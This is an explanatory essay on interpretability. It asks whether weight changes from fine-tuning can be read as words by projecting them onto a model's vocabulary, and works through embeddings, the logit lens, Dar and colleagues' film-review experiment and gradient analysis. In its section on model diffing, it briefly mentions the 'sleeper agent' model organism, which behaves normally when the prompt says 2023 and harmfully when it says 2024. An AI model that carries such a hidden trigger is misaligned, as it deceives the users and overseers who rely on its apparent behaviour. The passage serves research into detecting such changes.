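# Does fine-tuning change language models in a shared, readable embedding space?

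## Tokens, embeddings and what fine-tuning changes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and at each position it computes a score for every token that might come next. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, for instance to turn the model into a chat assistant. The base model is the model before the round of fine-tuning being discussed.

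Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, often billions of them, and people can learn little from the raw numbers. It may be possible to translate them into words instead. A language model contains one table that turns tokens into vectors and another that turns vectors into token scores, so researchers can run its internal vectors through these tables and get lists of words. Whether this works for the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version depends on whether the two models still map between tokens and vectors in the same way, and whether the resulting words describe what the training added.

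### From one token to the next

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack many similar layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying and editing model internals, uses the text "The official language of France is", which GPT-2 (an OpenAI model from 2019) completes with "French". We only need to follow the last token, "is".

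The embedding matrix E holds one vector of length d for each of the e items in the vocabulary. The vocabulary size e is much larger than d. In the biggest version of GPT-2, e is 50,257 and d is 1,600. The model looks up the vector for "is", and this vector becomes the starting value of the residual stream at that position. (GPT-2 also adds a vector that marks the position; newer models introduce position during the attention step.) The residual stream is a running vector of d numbers. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

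Next, an attention layer moves information between positions. It has several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the stream by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value at every position. It takes the inner product of the query at "is" with the key at each position up to that point, and the softmax function turns these products into weights that sum to one. If "France" gets a large weight, the head takes mostly the value from "France", multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at "is".

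The feed-forward layer that follows works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, and each neuron stores a key vector and a value vector, both of length d. A neuron's activation is the inner product of the stream with its key vector, passed through a nonlinear function. The layer multiplies each neuron's value vector by its activation and adds the result to the stream. Feed-forward layers often retrieve facts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), so one could plausibly add "French" to the stream after attention has brought over the information that the text is about France.

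After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix U, which has d rows and e columns. This gives e scores, called logits, which softmax turns into probabilities for the next token. This description omits layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each layer. Most of the theoretical work also ignores it, on the grounds that it mainly changes a vector's length.

### Weights that read and weights that write

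The query, key and value matrices take the stream as their input, and so do the feed-forward keys. Researchers say that these weights read from the stream. The attention output matrices and the feed-forward values produce the vectors that layers add to it, so they write. Many newer models have a gated feed-forward layer with one extra matrix, and that matrix reads. (The word "key" does double duty here. An attention key is a vector the head computes afresh for each text, whereas a feed-forward key is a stored weight.)

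How to interpret a weight change depends a good deal on whether the weight writes to the stream or reads from it. A change to a writing weight puts a new vector into the stream, which may raise the scores of particular tokens. A change to a reading weight alters when a neuron fires or which position a head draws on, so the model can behave quite differently without gaining any new vectors to add to the stream.

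### Translating vectors into words

Vocabulary projection means multiplying a vector of length d by the embedding or unembedding matrix and looking at the tokens with the highest scores. The scores form a vector in token space, which has one coordinate per vocabulary item. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) calls this space "embedding space".

Weights that write to the stream are the easy ones to interpret. A feed-forward value v enters the stream directly, so its projection vU shows which tokens it promotes. For example, Zhang and colleagues describe neurons whose values promote a cluster of tokens such as "press", "news" and "media".

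Reading weights take an extra step, because they never enter the stream; the layer only forms their inner product with it. Dar and colleagues, who work mostly with GPT-2, where a single matrix E does both jobs, rewrite that inner product so that it takes place in token space. Let E′ be a right inverse of E, a matrix with e rows and d columns such that EE′ is the identity. For a stream vector q and a feed-forward key k,

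q kᵀ = q E E′ kᵀ = (qE)(kE′ᵀ)ᵀ.

The left factor is the stream in token space, so kE′ᵀ is the key in token space, and its top tokens suggest what kind of content activates the neuron. The same method turns an attention head's combined query and key matrices into an e-by-e table that scores pairs of tokens. For GPT-2, this table has about 2.5 billion entries.

Multiplying by E loses no information as long as E has full rank, since the original d numbers can be recovered from all e scores. Keeping only the top few dozen scores does lose information. Dar and colleagues found that with the pseudo-inverse, the standard choice of E′, the top scores represent the vector poorly. In practice they use the transpose of E, which is not an exact inverse but approximates the vector better after truncation. Elhage and colleagues found that in larger models, embeddings and unembeddings concentrate in a fairly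 small fraction of the stream's dimensions. Layers can use most of the remaining dimensions to pass along other information, which need not resemble any word.

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies vocabulary projection to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. It gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. Barez and colleagues describe an example in which a twelve-layer model processes the sequence A B C A B. The correct continuation, C, might enter the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and rank first by the final layer.

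They also list the lens's weaknesses. It assumes that an intermediate vector already has the format the output layer expects, which can be false, especially in early layers. (Two later variants, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, transform the vector before unembedding it.) The evidence is also correlational, because the readout shows what information can be recovered from the vector but not whether later layers use it.

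### Tied and untied embeddings

Some models tie their embeddings, meaning that they use one matrix for both input and output (U = E in the notation above). Others learn two separate matrices. Tying saves parameters, which matters most in small models. The two matrices make up over 73 per cent of the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) and about 9 per cent of the 2.8-billion-parameter version. GPT-2 ties its embeddings. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as more recent tied models, and DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 as untied ones. Qwen3 models have tied embeddings up to 4 billion parameters and untied ones from 8 billion.

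Elhage and colleagues explain why the unembedding isn't the embedding run backwards. In a model with no layers, a token's embedding goes straight to the unembedding, so the best the model can do is learn which token tends to follow which. After "Barack" it should produce "Obama", but running the embedding backwards would produce "Barack" again.

Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, measured how far apart the input and output matrices end up, using two training runs of OLMo-1B, one tied and one untied. In the untied run, the input and output vectors of the same token were practically unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.012. After the best linear map from one set to the other, the similarity was 0.574. The tied matrix, again after a linear map, resembled the untied output matrix (0.719) more than the untied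 input matrix (0.525). The two runs used different versions of the training data, but in a second pair of models the tied matrix was also closer to the output matrix.

So a tied matrix is mostly an output matrix that also has to serve as the input matrix. In an untied model, projecting the same vector through E and through U can give different word lists, so a list means little unless the reader knows which matrix produced it. U seems the obvious choice for writing weights in late layers. E may suit reading weights in early layers, because the stream there still consists largely of input embeddings.

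### Kinds of fine-tuning and the parameters they touch

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after each stage of training and counted the parameters that had changed by more than 0.00001. The counts show roughly what each method changes.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict, token by token, example answers that people or other models have written. It changes most of the model's parameters; only 6 to 15 per cent were unchanged afterwards.

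Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. A common algorithm for this is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Preference training left 81 per cent of parameters unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tulu 3, and 95 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter version.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a checker or a learned reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, starting directly from a pretrained model, and 86 per cent of the parameters did not change.

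LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the base weights and learns a correction to each chosen matrix, which is the product of two thin matrices. It can be used with any of the training signals above. Practitioners usually apply these corrections to the attention and feed-forward matrices and leave the embeddings unchanged.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the sparse changes from preference training and reinforcement learning are spread about evenly over almost all matrices, both those that read and those that write, with layer normalisation as the main exception. The changes also had more than 99 per cent of the maximum possible rank, which makes them harder to translate than a LoRA correction. A LoRA correction of rank 16 is a sum of sixteen terms, each of which reads one direction and writes another, so a person can project all thirty-two vectors and look at them. A full-rank change can't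 be written as a sum of so few terms, even if most of its entries are zero.

The percentages warrant some caution because the models store their weights in a coarse 16-bit format, which can round small changes away. The division by algorithm is also less clear than it looks. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model would already produce, and supervised fine-tuning on the model's own filtered answers also produced sparse changes.

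### Comparing two models

Model diffing means comparing a fine-tuned model with its base to find what training changed. One can start from the weight difference, the fine-tuned parameters minus the base parameters, which requires no input text. One can also run both models on the same text and take the activation difference, the fine-tuned model's internal vector minus the base model's at the same layer and position.

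A single activation usually represents many features at once, since networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, each meant to represent one feature, and rewrites an activation as a sum of a few of them. A crosscoder learns such a dictionary jointly on two models, which lets researchers classify a feature as shared or specific to one model. Vocabulary projection also works on these directions, since they are vectors too. For example, Zhang and colleagues describe a feature whose top tokens include "Food" and "food".

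Researchers test whether a direction affects a model's behavior by intervening on it. Steering adds the direction, scaled by a chosen strength, to the model's activations during a run, while ablation removes the component of the activations along it. If a chat model refuses more requests when researchers add a direction and fewer when they remove it, the direction influences refusal. A null result is weaker evidence because a second pathway may carry the same information, as Barez and colleagues note.

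Testing methods for finding changes also requires cases where the change is already known. Researchers create these by fine-tuning a model to have a particular property, and they call the result a model organism. One well-known example, the "sleeper agent", behaves normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but harmfully when it gives 2024.

### Three claims and three views

The idea that fine-tuning works in a shared, readable space combines three claims, and each can be true or false without the others.

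The coordinate claim is that a given vector means the same thing in both models. The architecture doesn't guarantee this. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Separately trained models do end up with different coordinates. The output matrices of the two OLMo-1B runs had a cosine similarity of 0.014 before rotation and 0.669 after the best rotation. A fine-tuned model starts with its base model's coordinates, so the question is how far fine-tuning moves them.

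The readability claim is that applying vocabulary projection to the difference between the base and fine-tuned models gives words that describe the training. This could fail even if the two models share coordinates, because the change might lie in dimensions the token tables barely use. If fine-tuning has moved the coordinates, each model might still be perfectly readable through its own tables, but subtracting one from the other could give nonsense.

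The causal claim is that the readable part of the weight difference produces the new behaviour. A weight difference might project to a list of words about films without affecting how the model classifies a review.

Researchers have taken three broad positions on what fine-tuning does. Dar and colleagues hold that it makes word-like changes, and they report that the changes from fine-tuning GPT-2 on film reviews project to words of praise and complaint. Work led by Samyak Jain and by Nikhil Prakash supports the view that fine-tuning mostly redirects or strengthens computations the base model already had. Researchers who compare models with crosscoders, including Jack Lindsey and Clément Dumas, look for features that fine-tuning has added, which may be too abstract to name with a single token.

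## The view that weight changes read as words

The argument that fine-tuning makes word-like changes began with research on models that had not been fine-tuned. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) found that the value vectors in feed-forward layers tend to promote groups of related tokens. Dar, Geva and colleagues extended this way of reading weights to the attention matrices and the feed-forward keys. Their film-review experiment, the main evidence for this view, applies the method to the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning.

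### Feed-forward values promote groups of tokens

In symbols, a feed-forward layer adds m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … to the residual stream, with v for a neuron's value vector and m for its activation. Geva and colleagues worked out what a single term does to the prediction. Suppose the stream is x, and the model were to predict the next token straight from this layer. Once the layer has added mv, the probability of a token w with embedding e_w is proportional to

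exp(e_w · x) × exp(m e_w · v).

The first factor is the token's existing score. The second depends on m, which is the same for every token, and on e_w · v, which doesn't depend on the text. So each value vector gives a fixed ranking of the vocabulary, and a positive activation raises the scores of the tokens at the top.

Geva and colleagues tested whether people could make sense of the top tokens in these rankings. They picked ten value vectors at random from each layer of two models, the 12-layer GPT-2 and WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students in language processing looked at the top 30 tokens for each vector and described any pattern that covered at least four of them. One GPT-2 vector promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi", and another promoted "which", "whose", "whom" and "wherein".

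In GPT-2, the students tied 37 per cent of the top tokens to some concept, compared with 16 per cent for random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. In WikiLM, the figures were 55 and 23 per cent. The results for random vectors show how often careful people find a pattern in a list that has none. Geva and colleagues nonetheless think the students missed some real concepts, because the task was hard (8.5 minutes per vector on average) and some patterns required knowledge such as which European villages lie near rivers.

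The output of a whole feed-forward layer was much harder to read than the vectors that make it up. Excluding stopwords and punctuation, the students could place only 12 per cent of its top tokens in GPT-2. A sum of readable vectors can therefore be unreadable, and so can the difference between two of them. This matters for fine-tuning because a value vector might be readable both before and after training even if the change in it is not.

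The second piece of evidence is causal. When Geva and colleagues increased the activations of ten value vectors in GPT-2, the toxicity of the text it generated fell by almost half. So there is some evidence that the word lists for pretrained value vectors correspond to what those vectors do.

### Extending the projection to every weight

Dar and colleagues extend the projection from value vectors to the other weights by inserting EE′, the embedding matrix times its right inverse, next to each stream vector. For feed-forward keys, this gives the projection kE′ᵀ.

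For attention, they first combine each head's matrices in pairs. The query and key matrices only ever act together, as W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ. If the stream is x at the position doing the attending and y at the position it might attend to, the attention score before scaling is

x W_QK yᵀ = (xE)(E′ W_QK E′ᵀ)(yE)ᵀ.

The outer factors are the two stream vectors in token space. The middle factor is the table that scores pairs of tokens.

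The value and output matrices combine into W_VO = W_V W_O. When a head attends to a position with stream x, it adds a multiple of xW_VO to the stream elsewhere. Since this is something the head writes, it makes sense to multiply it by E:

(x W_VO) E = (xE)(E′ W_VO E).

This table maps tokens to tokens. In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, Dar and colleagues found a head in layer 20 whose strongest pairs include "under" with "regime" and "on" with "behalf". A head in layer 19 pairs the first letter of a word with its ending, such as "G" with "vernment". They picked these heads by hand from the model's 384, so we can't tell from the examples how common such heads are.

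The tables are unwieldy, but splitting the combined matrices into vectors avoids them. Each matrix is a sum of products of two vectors, with 64 products per head in GPT-2 medium. In W_VO, each product pairs a column of W_V, which reads from the stream, with a row of W_O, which writes to it. Dar and colleagues call these vectors subheads. A pair of subheads works much like a feed-forward neuron's key and value. Each subhead has length d, so it can be projected onto the vocabulary by itself.

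| Weight | What it does | Exact projection | Projection used in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward value v | writes | vE | vE |
| Feed-forward key k | reads | kE′ᵀ | kE |
| Query-key matrix | reads at two positions | E′W_QK E′ᵀ | EᵀW_QK E |
| Value-output matrix | reads, then writes | E′W_VO E | EᵀW_VO E |
| Query, key or value subhead w | reads | wE′ᵀ | wE |
| Output subhead w | writes | wE | wE |

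The algebra can't show that any of these projections mean something to a reader, since the identities hold for every full-rank E, including a table of random numbers. Dar and colleagues explicitly assume that because the stream is readable in token space, the weights that interact with it should be readable too.

They tested this on GPT-2 medium with 60 film reviews. At each position, they took the top 100 tokens of the layer's output and counted how many were also among the top 100 tokens of the layer's most active weight vectors. The overlap was larger than when they swapped in a layer output from a random position. They also found that the key and value of the same neuron share more top tokens than a random key and value, although only about 5 per cent of the same-neuron pairs share 15 or more out of 100. Their printed example pairs, on topics such as months and the media, come from that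 5 per cent.

### Why the transpose

The pseudo-inverse, E⁺ = Eᵀ(EEᵀ)⁻¹, guarantees the right inner product when all 50,257 token scores are kept, but that is too many for a person to read. To justify using the transpose instead, Dar and colleagues tested how well each matrix preserves inner products when most scores are dropped. For two vectors x and y, they computed the token scores of x, set all but the k largest to zero, used either the transpose or the pseudo-inverse to form the inner product with y, and compared the result with the true inner product. With 300 random vectors and k = 1,000, the average similarity was 0.83 for the transpose and 0.10 for the pseudo-inverse.

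The transpose's advantage over the pseudo-inverse shrinks and then reverses as k grows, and the two perform about equally well for actual stream vectors. In GPT-2 large, the pseudo-inverse gives erratic but better results at most values of k. Dar and colleagues still recommend the transpose there because it is more predictable. The transpose would be an exact inverse, up to scale, only if E stretched all directions equally. Earlier research had shown that embedding matrices don't do this, so the claim is only that GPT-2's matrix comes close enough.

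A second argument for the transpose involves no inverse, so I think most readers will find it more convincing. One can think of a neuron's key as a detector that responds to a stream vector in proportion to the inner product of the two. Each entry of kE is the key's inner product with one token's embedding, so it gives the neuron's response, before the nonlinearity, to a stream that contains only that embedding. In the first version of the paper, Dar and colleagues also conjectured that the transpose works because GPT-2 learns by using E to put tokens into the stream and Eᵀ to get predictions out.

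### What the projections leave out

The derivation ignores biases and layer normalisation. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's components, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each component by its own learned gain, and adds a learned bias. The usual reason for ignoring it, that it mainly changes a vector's length, applies only to the division, because multiplying the components by different gains generally changes the vector's direction too.

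In *How to Dissect a Muppet*, Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) split each output vector of BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words, into an exact sum of four terms. These come from the input embedding, the attention layers, the feed-forward layers, and the biases together with the mean shifts. They measured each term's share as its inner product with the total, divided by the total's squared length, so that the shares add up to one. The bias term accounted for up to 23 per cent of the output. BERT normalises after each sublayer and GPT-2 normalises before it, so this figure doesn't apply to GPT-2. Still, a list of projected weight differences omits any change that fine-tuning made to the gains and biases.

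The same measurements raise a problem for the detector argument, because the input embedding's share of the BERT vector had dropped to 4.5 per cent by the last layer. If GPT-2 is similar, the residual stream near the top of the network rarely resembles a bare token embedding, so a neuron's response to one may poorly predict what activates it in practice.

In practice, leaving out normalisation seems to do little harm to the word lists. Geva and colleagues repeated their analysis with normalisation, and their findings held. Dar and colleagues found that weights project well without it, though they apply it to stream vectors.

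### Fine-tuning GPT-2 on film reviews

For the fine-tuning experiment, Dar and colleagues took GPT-2 base (117 million parameters, 12 layers) and added a classification head, a small output layer that labels a text as positive or negative. They trained the head and the top three layers on IMDB, which has 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. They then subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and projected the differences into token space.

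Each layer has six groups of weight vectors: feed-forward keys and values, and the query, key, value and output subheads. The researchers randomly sampled four difference vectors from each group in each of the three layers, 72 in total. They looked at the top tokens of each difference vector and of its negation, since a change away from a direction can be as informative as a change towards it. They then judged by eye whether the tokens were related to sentiment.

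All twelve feed-forward keys qualified. In layer 9, three of the four query subheads, three of the four key subheads and all four value subheads also qualified. In layer 11, only two of the four key subheads did. None of the twelve feed-forward values or twelve output subheads qualified.

The table lists some high-scoring tokens for five of the vectors from layer 9. A # marks a token that continues a word.

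| Weight | Difference | Negated difference |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward key | amazing, movies, wonderful, love, cinematic | seiz, coerc, Citiz, targ, looph |
| Feed-forward key | incompetence, crap, useless, pointless, idiots | Together, versatile, richness, forefront, inspiring |
| Query subhead | bogus, faux, spurious, nonsense, inept | strengthens, adjusts, evolves, helps, grew |
| Key subhead | Then, Instead, Unfortunately, Why, Sometimes | any, #ady, #imate, #cussion, #ze |
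| Value subhead | #etooth, #ogenesis, #verning, broker, threatens | honestly, definitely, hilarious, alot, amazing |

Some vectors contrast blame with praise, as in the second row. More often, one side contains words about films and the other mixes word fragments with bureaucratic language. The key subhead in the fourth row is odd because it contains hardly any sentiment words. But "Unfortunately" and "Instead" often introduce a reviewer's verdict, so a head that attends to them more strongly could plausibly help with the task.

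The new classification head also projects to words. Its vector for the negative label gives "lame", "crap", "incompetent" and "bland". The list for the positive label starts with fragments such as "#yssey" and "#knit", and "cherish" and "loves" appear further down.

Two features of the set-up help in interpreting this. Dar and colleagues trained only the top layers, so the embedding matrix E was the same before and after fine-tuning. The training signal came through the classification head, so training never rewarded the model for producing the word "amazing", only for recognising that a review was favourable.

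That fits the pattern across weight groups, in which all four groups that produced sentiment words read from the stream and the two that produced none write to it. Dar and colleagues call this curious, and it is the reverse of what Geva's work suggests, where the writing weights were the readable ones. The difference probably comes from how gradient descent updates each kind of weight. Because the sentiment words came only from reading weights, they show what a layer has become more or less sensitive to, but little about what the layer does after detecting it.

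### One space for several models

Dar and colleagues argue that if transformers work in token space, the weights of different models should be comparable in a single linear space determined by the vocabulary alone. They tested this in two experiments.

In the first, they used separately trained copies of BERT that differ only in their random seed. For each type of weight, such as the feed-forward values, they projected the vectors from two copies with each copy's own embedding matrix, then correlated every vector from one copy with every vector from the other. They averaged the absolute correlations for each pair of layers and used a standard matching algorithm to pair the layers one to one, maximizing the total. For all types of weight, layers tended to pair with the same-numbered layer in the other copy. Without the projection, the pairing looked random.

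This is decent evidence that the embedding matrices translate between models whose raw coordinates are unrelated. The result is more notable because BERT has a nonlinear step before its token scores, which the theory doesn't allow for. But the measure is an average over millions of vector pairs, so layers could match because vectors at a given depth share a general tendency, such as favouring common tokens, even if few individual vectors have a counterpart in the other model.

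The second experiment, which they call zero-shot stitching, is harder to pass. It joins the lower part of one model to the upper part of another with no further training. GPT-2 medium, which they had not fine-tuned, supplied the lower layers. The upper part was the three fine-tuned layers and classification head of GPT-2 base. (Elsewhere in the paper they describe the transfer as going from a fine-tuned model to a pretrained one, but this is the arrangement in their account of the design.)

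GPT-2 medium's stream has length 1,024, and the base model's has length 768. To convert the first into the second, the method multiplies GPT-2 medium's stream by E_A E_B⁺, where A is the medium model and B the base model. E_A turns the stream into token scores, and E_B⁺ turns those scores into a stream vector for the base model. This step does use the pseudo-inverse, since nobody has to read the scores along the way.

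Three of eleven runs with different seeds produced a classifier clearly better than chance, with about 70 per cent accuracy on IMDB. In these three, the join was near the top of GPT-2 medium. The other eight runs stayed around 50 per cent, the accuracy expected from guessing.

An accuracy of 70 per cent on a large test set is unlikely to be luck, so some information about sentiment must have survived the translation. But a two-way classifier may need only one direction to survive, roughly the one that separates praise from complaint. And if both models operated in one shared space, stitching should have worked in nearly every run. I think the result shows that token space captures part of what the two models have in common, but not necessarily the part a given task depends on.

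Neither experiment tests the case that matters most for fine-tuning, where one model starts from the other's weights. The two models' coordinates should agree much more easily in that case.

### Which inner product?

When Dar and colleagues project a reading weight with the transpose, they use the ordinary dot product of two vectors to measure how related the vectors are. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that training gives no reason to expect this to work.

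The model's probabilities depend only on the products λ · γ, where λ is the final stream vector and γ is a token's unembedding vector. Suppose we replace every γ with Aγ + β and every λ with A⁻ᵀλ, where A is any invertible matrix and β is any constant vector. Each product changes by an amount that is the same for all tokens, and softmax cancels it. The predictions are identical, so both versions do equally well on the training objective. But the dot product of two unembedding vectors and the angle between them can be quite different.

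The objection doesn't apply to the writing weights. A value vector v is added to the residual stream, so vU is a product of the λ · γ kind and hardly depends on the choice of coordinates. But reading weights and unembedding vectors are both multiplied with the stream, so training doesn't fix their dot product with each other. This is a problem for the fine-tuning result of Dar and colleagues, which is entirely about reading weights.

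GPT-2's tied embeddings provide a partial defence. The model uses the same vector to add a token to the residual stream and to compute that token's score from the stream at the end. Among linear changes of coordinates, only rotations and reflections allow one vector to serve both uses, and these preserve dot products. In a model with untied embeddings, the results are also independent of the choice of coordinates if reading weights are projected with the input matrix, as the detector argument already suggests, but not if they are projected with the unembedding matrix. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes a related, more general point by treating the idea that models represent concepts as directions as a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they count as the same.

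Even if coordinates are fixed up to rotation, the dot product may not track meaning. Park and colleagues propose a causal inner product instead, which makes the directions for causally separable concepts orthogonal. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, such as a word's language (English or French) and its gender (male or female). They prove that, under some conditions, this inner product also converts the direction that measures a concept into the direction that changes it when added to the stream. If the ordinary dot product were causal, this conversion would be the plain transpose.

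To find such an inner product, Park and colleagues assume that causally separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. For example, learning that a random word is French tells you little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The simplest inner product that follows from this assumption uses the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. In GPT-2, this amounts to projecting with the pseudo-inverse, apart from a constant and the subtraction of the mean embedding. Park's criterion therefore favors the pseudo-inverse, which Dar and colleagues rejected because its top tokens represent a vector poorly. Projecting the film-review differences both ways would be a useful comparison.

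Park and colleagues tested their inner product on Llama 2 and found that it respected semantic structure. Later work, such as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), builds on it. However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a forum post that re-examines this line of research, reports that the orthogonality cited as evidence appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. If so, finding orthogonal directions does little to confirm that the geometry is right.

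### How much the film-review experiment supports

The judging is the most obvious weakness. The people who judged whether a list was about sentiment knew that the model had trained on sentiment, and they had no random vectors for comparison. Geva's students, who did have them, placed 16 per cent of the tokens from random vectors. But the sentiment judges found nothing in any of the 24 writing vectors. If they had been seeing sentiment wherever they looked, they should have found it in some of those too.

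The counts also overstate the number of independent successes. The same tokens recur across layers and weight groups, with "crap" and "idiots" on one side and "#knit" and "pioneering" on the other. Training on a single yes-or-no label may well have pushed many weights along a common direction, in which case the lists largely repeat one finding.

Sentiment is also a favourable test case because individual words such as "wonderful" and "inept" largely determine whether a review is positive, so a model can do the task well by detecting them. It is much less clear which words to expect from a model that has learned to check its arithmetic or ask for clarification. A test of one small model on one task can't settle this, though other researchers have since tried related methods on larger models.

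Dar and colleagues also did not test whether the readable part of the weight difference accounts for the classifier's accuracy. They could, for example, have kept only the part of each difference that lies along the sentiment words' embeddings and measured the classifier's accuracy. Without such a test, the unreadable changes in the writing weights might matter just as much.

Dar and colleagues qualify much of this. They changed "theoretical analysis" in the first version of their paper to "conceptual framework" in a later one. They claim that abstracting away from the details of a model is possible "at least in part", and they report that stitching beats chance "but not consistently". In their limitations section, they say that evidence for the vocabulary view doesn't rule out other factors and that a better choice of E′ may exist. They also say that most of their results come from GPT-2,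 partly because the framework requires a linear step from the stream to the token scores.

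## How a gradient step writes tokens into weights

In the film-review experiment, sentiment words appeared only in the changes to reading weights. The way training computes weight changes helps explain this result, and why weight differences contain words at all. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) shows that each change to a feed-forward layer combines the layer's input vectors on the training text with the errors that training sends back, and both can project to tokens.

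### One step as an outer product

During training, a loss L measures the language model's mistakes. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Backpropagation then works through the layers in reverse and computes how much a small change in each number in them would change the loss.

Take a matrix W that turns an input x into an output z = xW. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to z, which we can think of as the error arriving from the layers above. By the chain rule,

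∂L/∂W = xᵀδ.

This is an outer product, so the entry in row a and column b is x_a δ_b. Every column is a multiple of x and every row is a multiple of δ. A text of n tokens contributes one such product per position, so the gradient's rank is at most n. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small learning rate η and subtracts the result from W.

For a single neuron in a feed-forward layer, the changes to its key k and its value v are

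Δk = −η Σ aᵢxᵢ and Δv = −η Σ mᵢδᵢ,

where the sums run over positions i. Here xᵢ is the stream vector the layer receives, aᵢ is the error on the neuron's input (a single number), mᵢ is the neuron's activation, and δᵢ is the error on the layer's output. So the key moves along the training inputs, and the value moves along the errors.

Katz and colleagues call these two changes "imprint" and "shift". If the model sees the same input x again after one step, the inner product of x with the key has changed by −ηa‖x‖², so the neuron responds more or less strongly, depending on the sign of a. The change in the value alters the layer's output by −ηm²δ. Since m² can't be negative, every neuron shifts the output in the same direction, against the error, even if its activation was negative.

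Katz and colleagues don't analyze attention, but the formula holds for any matrix multiplication. Gradient steps therefore also move the query, key and value subheads along training inputs, and the output subheads along errors. Because reading and writing weights are updated along different vectors, a projection may work for one and fail for the other.

### Why the error projects to tokens

At the model's output, the error on each token's logit is the probability p the model gave that token, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. Backpropagation multiplies these errors by the unembedding vectors u to get the error on the final stream vector. If t is the correct token, the direction that reduces the loss is

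(1 − p_t)u_t − Σ p_k u_k,

where the sum covers all the other tokens. Training thus pushes the stream towards the vector of the correct token and away from the tokens the model expected instead.

A toy model with three tokens and a two-dimensional stream shows what this looks like. Let the vectors be (1, 0) for "good", (−1, 0) for "bad" and (0, 1) for "film", and let the final stream vector be (0, 1). The logits are 0, 0 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. If the correct token is "good", the descent direction is

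0.79 × (1, 0) − 0.21 × (−1, 0) − 0.58 × (0, 1) = (1.00, −0.58).

Projecting this back onto the vocabulary gives +1.00 for "good", −0.58 for "film" and −1.00 for "bad". The top token is the one we trained on. The bottom of the list is less faithful. "Bad" scores lower than "film", the model's biggest mistake, because the vector for "bad" points directly away from the vector for "good".

Real models have the same problem on a much larger scale, since they compress errors on tens of thousands of tokens into a few thousand dimensions. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, measured how much of the error was lost in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, using ordinary web text. Between 95 and 99 per cent of the error vector's norm lay in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to zero. The remainder mostly had a cosine similarity of 0.1 to 0.3 with the original error vector.

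The correct token's coefficient was better preserved than these figures suggest. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it kept its sign on average. The five to ten largest coefficients shrank a lot but remained correlated with the originals, while those of unlikely tokens became noisier. The training target should therefore appear in a projected error, but tokens further down the list are much less reliable.

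### Reading gradients in GPT-2 and Llama 2

Katz and colleagues tested their account on several sizes of GPT-2 and on Llama2-7B. They took 100 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs factual prompts with new, usually false answers. For each prompt, they ran one backward pass with the new answer as the target, using plain gradient descent and no batching.

The gradients had the predicted rank. Outside the last layer, it equalled the number of tokens in the prompt more than 98.5 per cent of the time. In the last layer it was 1, because only the final position can affect the prediction there. The low rank makes the gradients far easier to inspect. Each feed-forward matrix in GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons, but for the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for", six input vectors or six error vectors span the whole gradient.

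Because gradient descent subtracts the errors, it adds the tokens at the bottom of each error's list. When the target for the Messi prompt was "Paris", the error at the last token in layer 14 had "Paris" and "Copenhagen" at the bottom. In Llama2-7B, the error for the same edit also had "Barcelona" and "Argentina" at the top, so the update removes the old answer as it adds the new one. Across all the prompts, the target was among the lowest-ranked tokens in the last token's error in most layers of every model. It wasn't always at the very bottom. When the target for "Eddy Cue is employed by" was "BBC", that token came third from the bottom.

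The inputs also project to words, but generally not to the words in the prompt. In layer 14, the input at "plays" gives "football" and "golf", and the input at "for" gives "Team". These are the model's intermediate predictions of what comes next. A word list from a changed key may therefore show what the model predicted while processing the training text, even if those words never appear in it.

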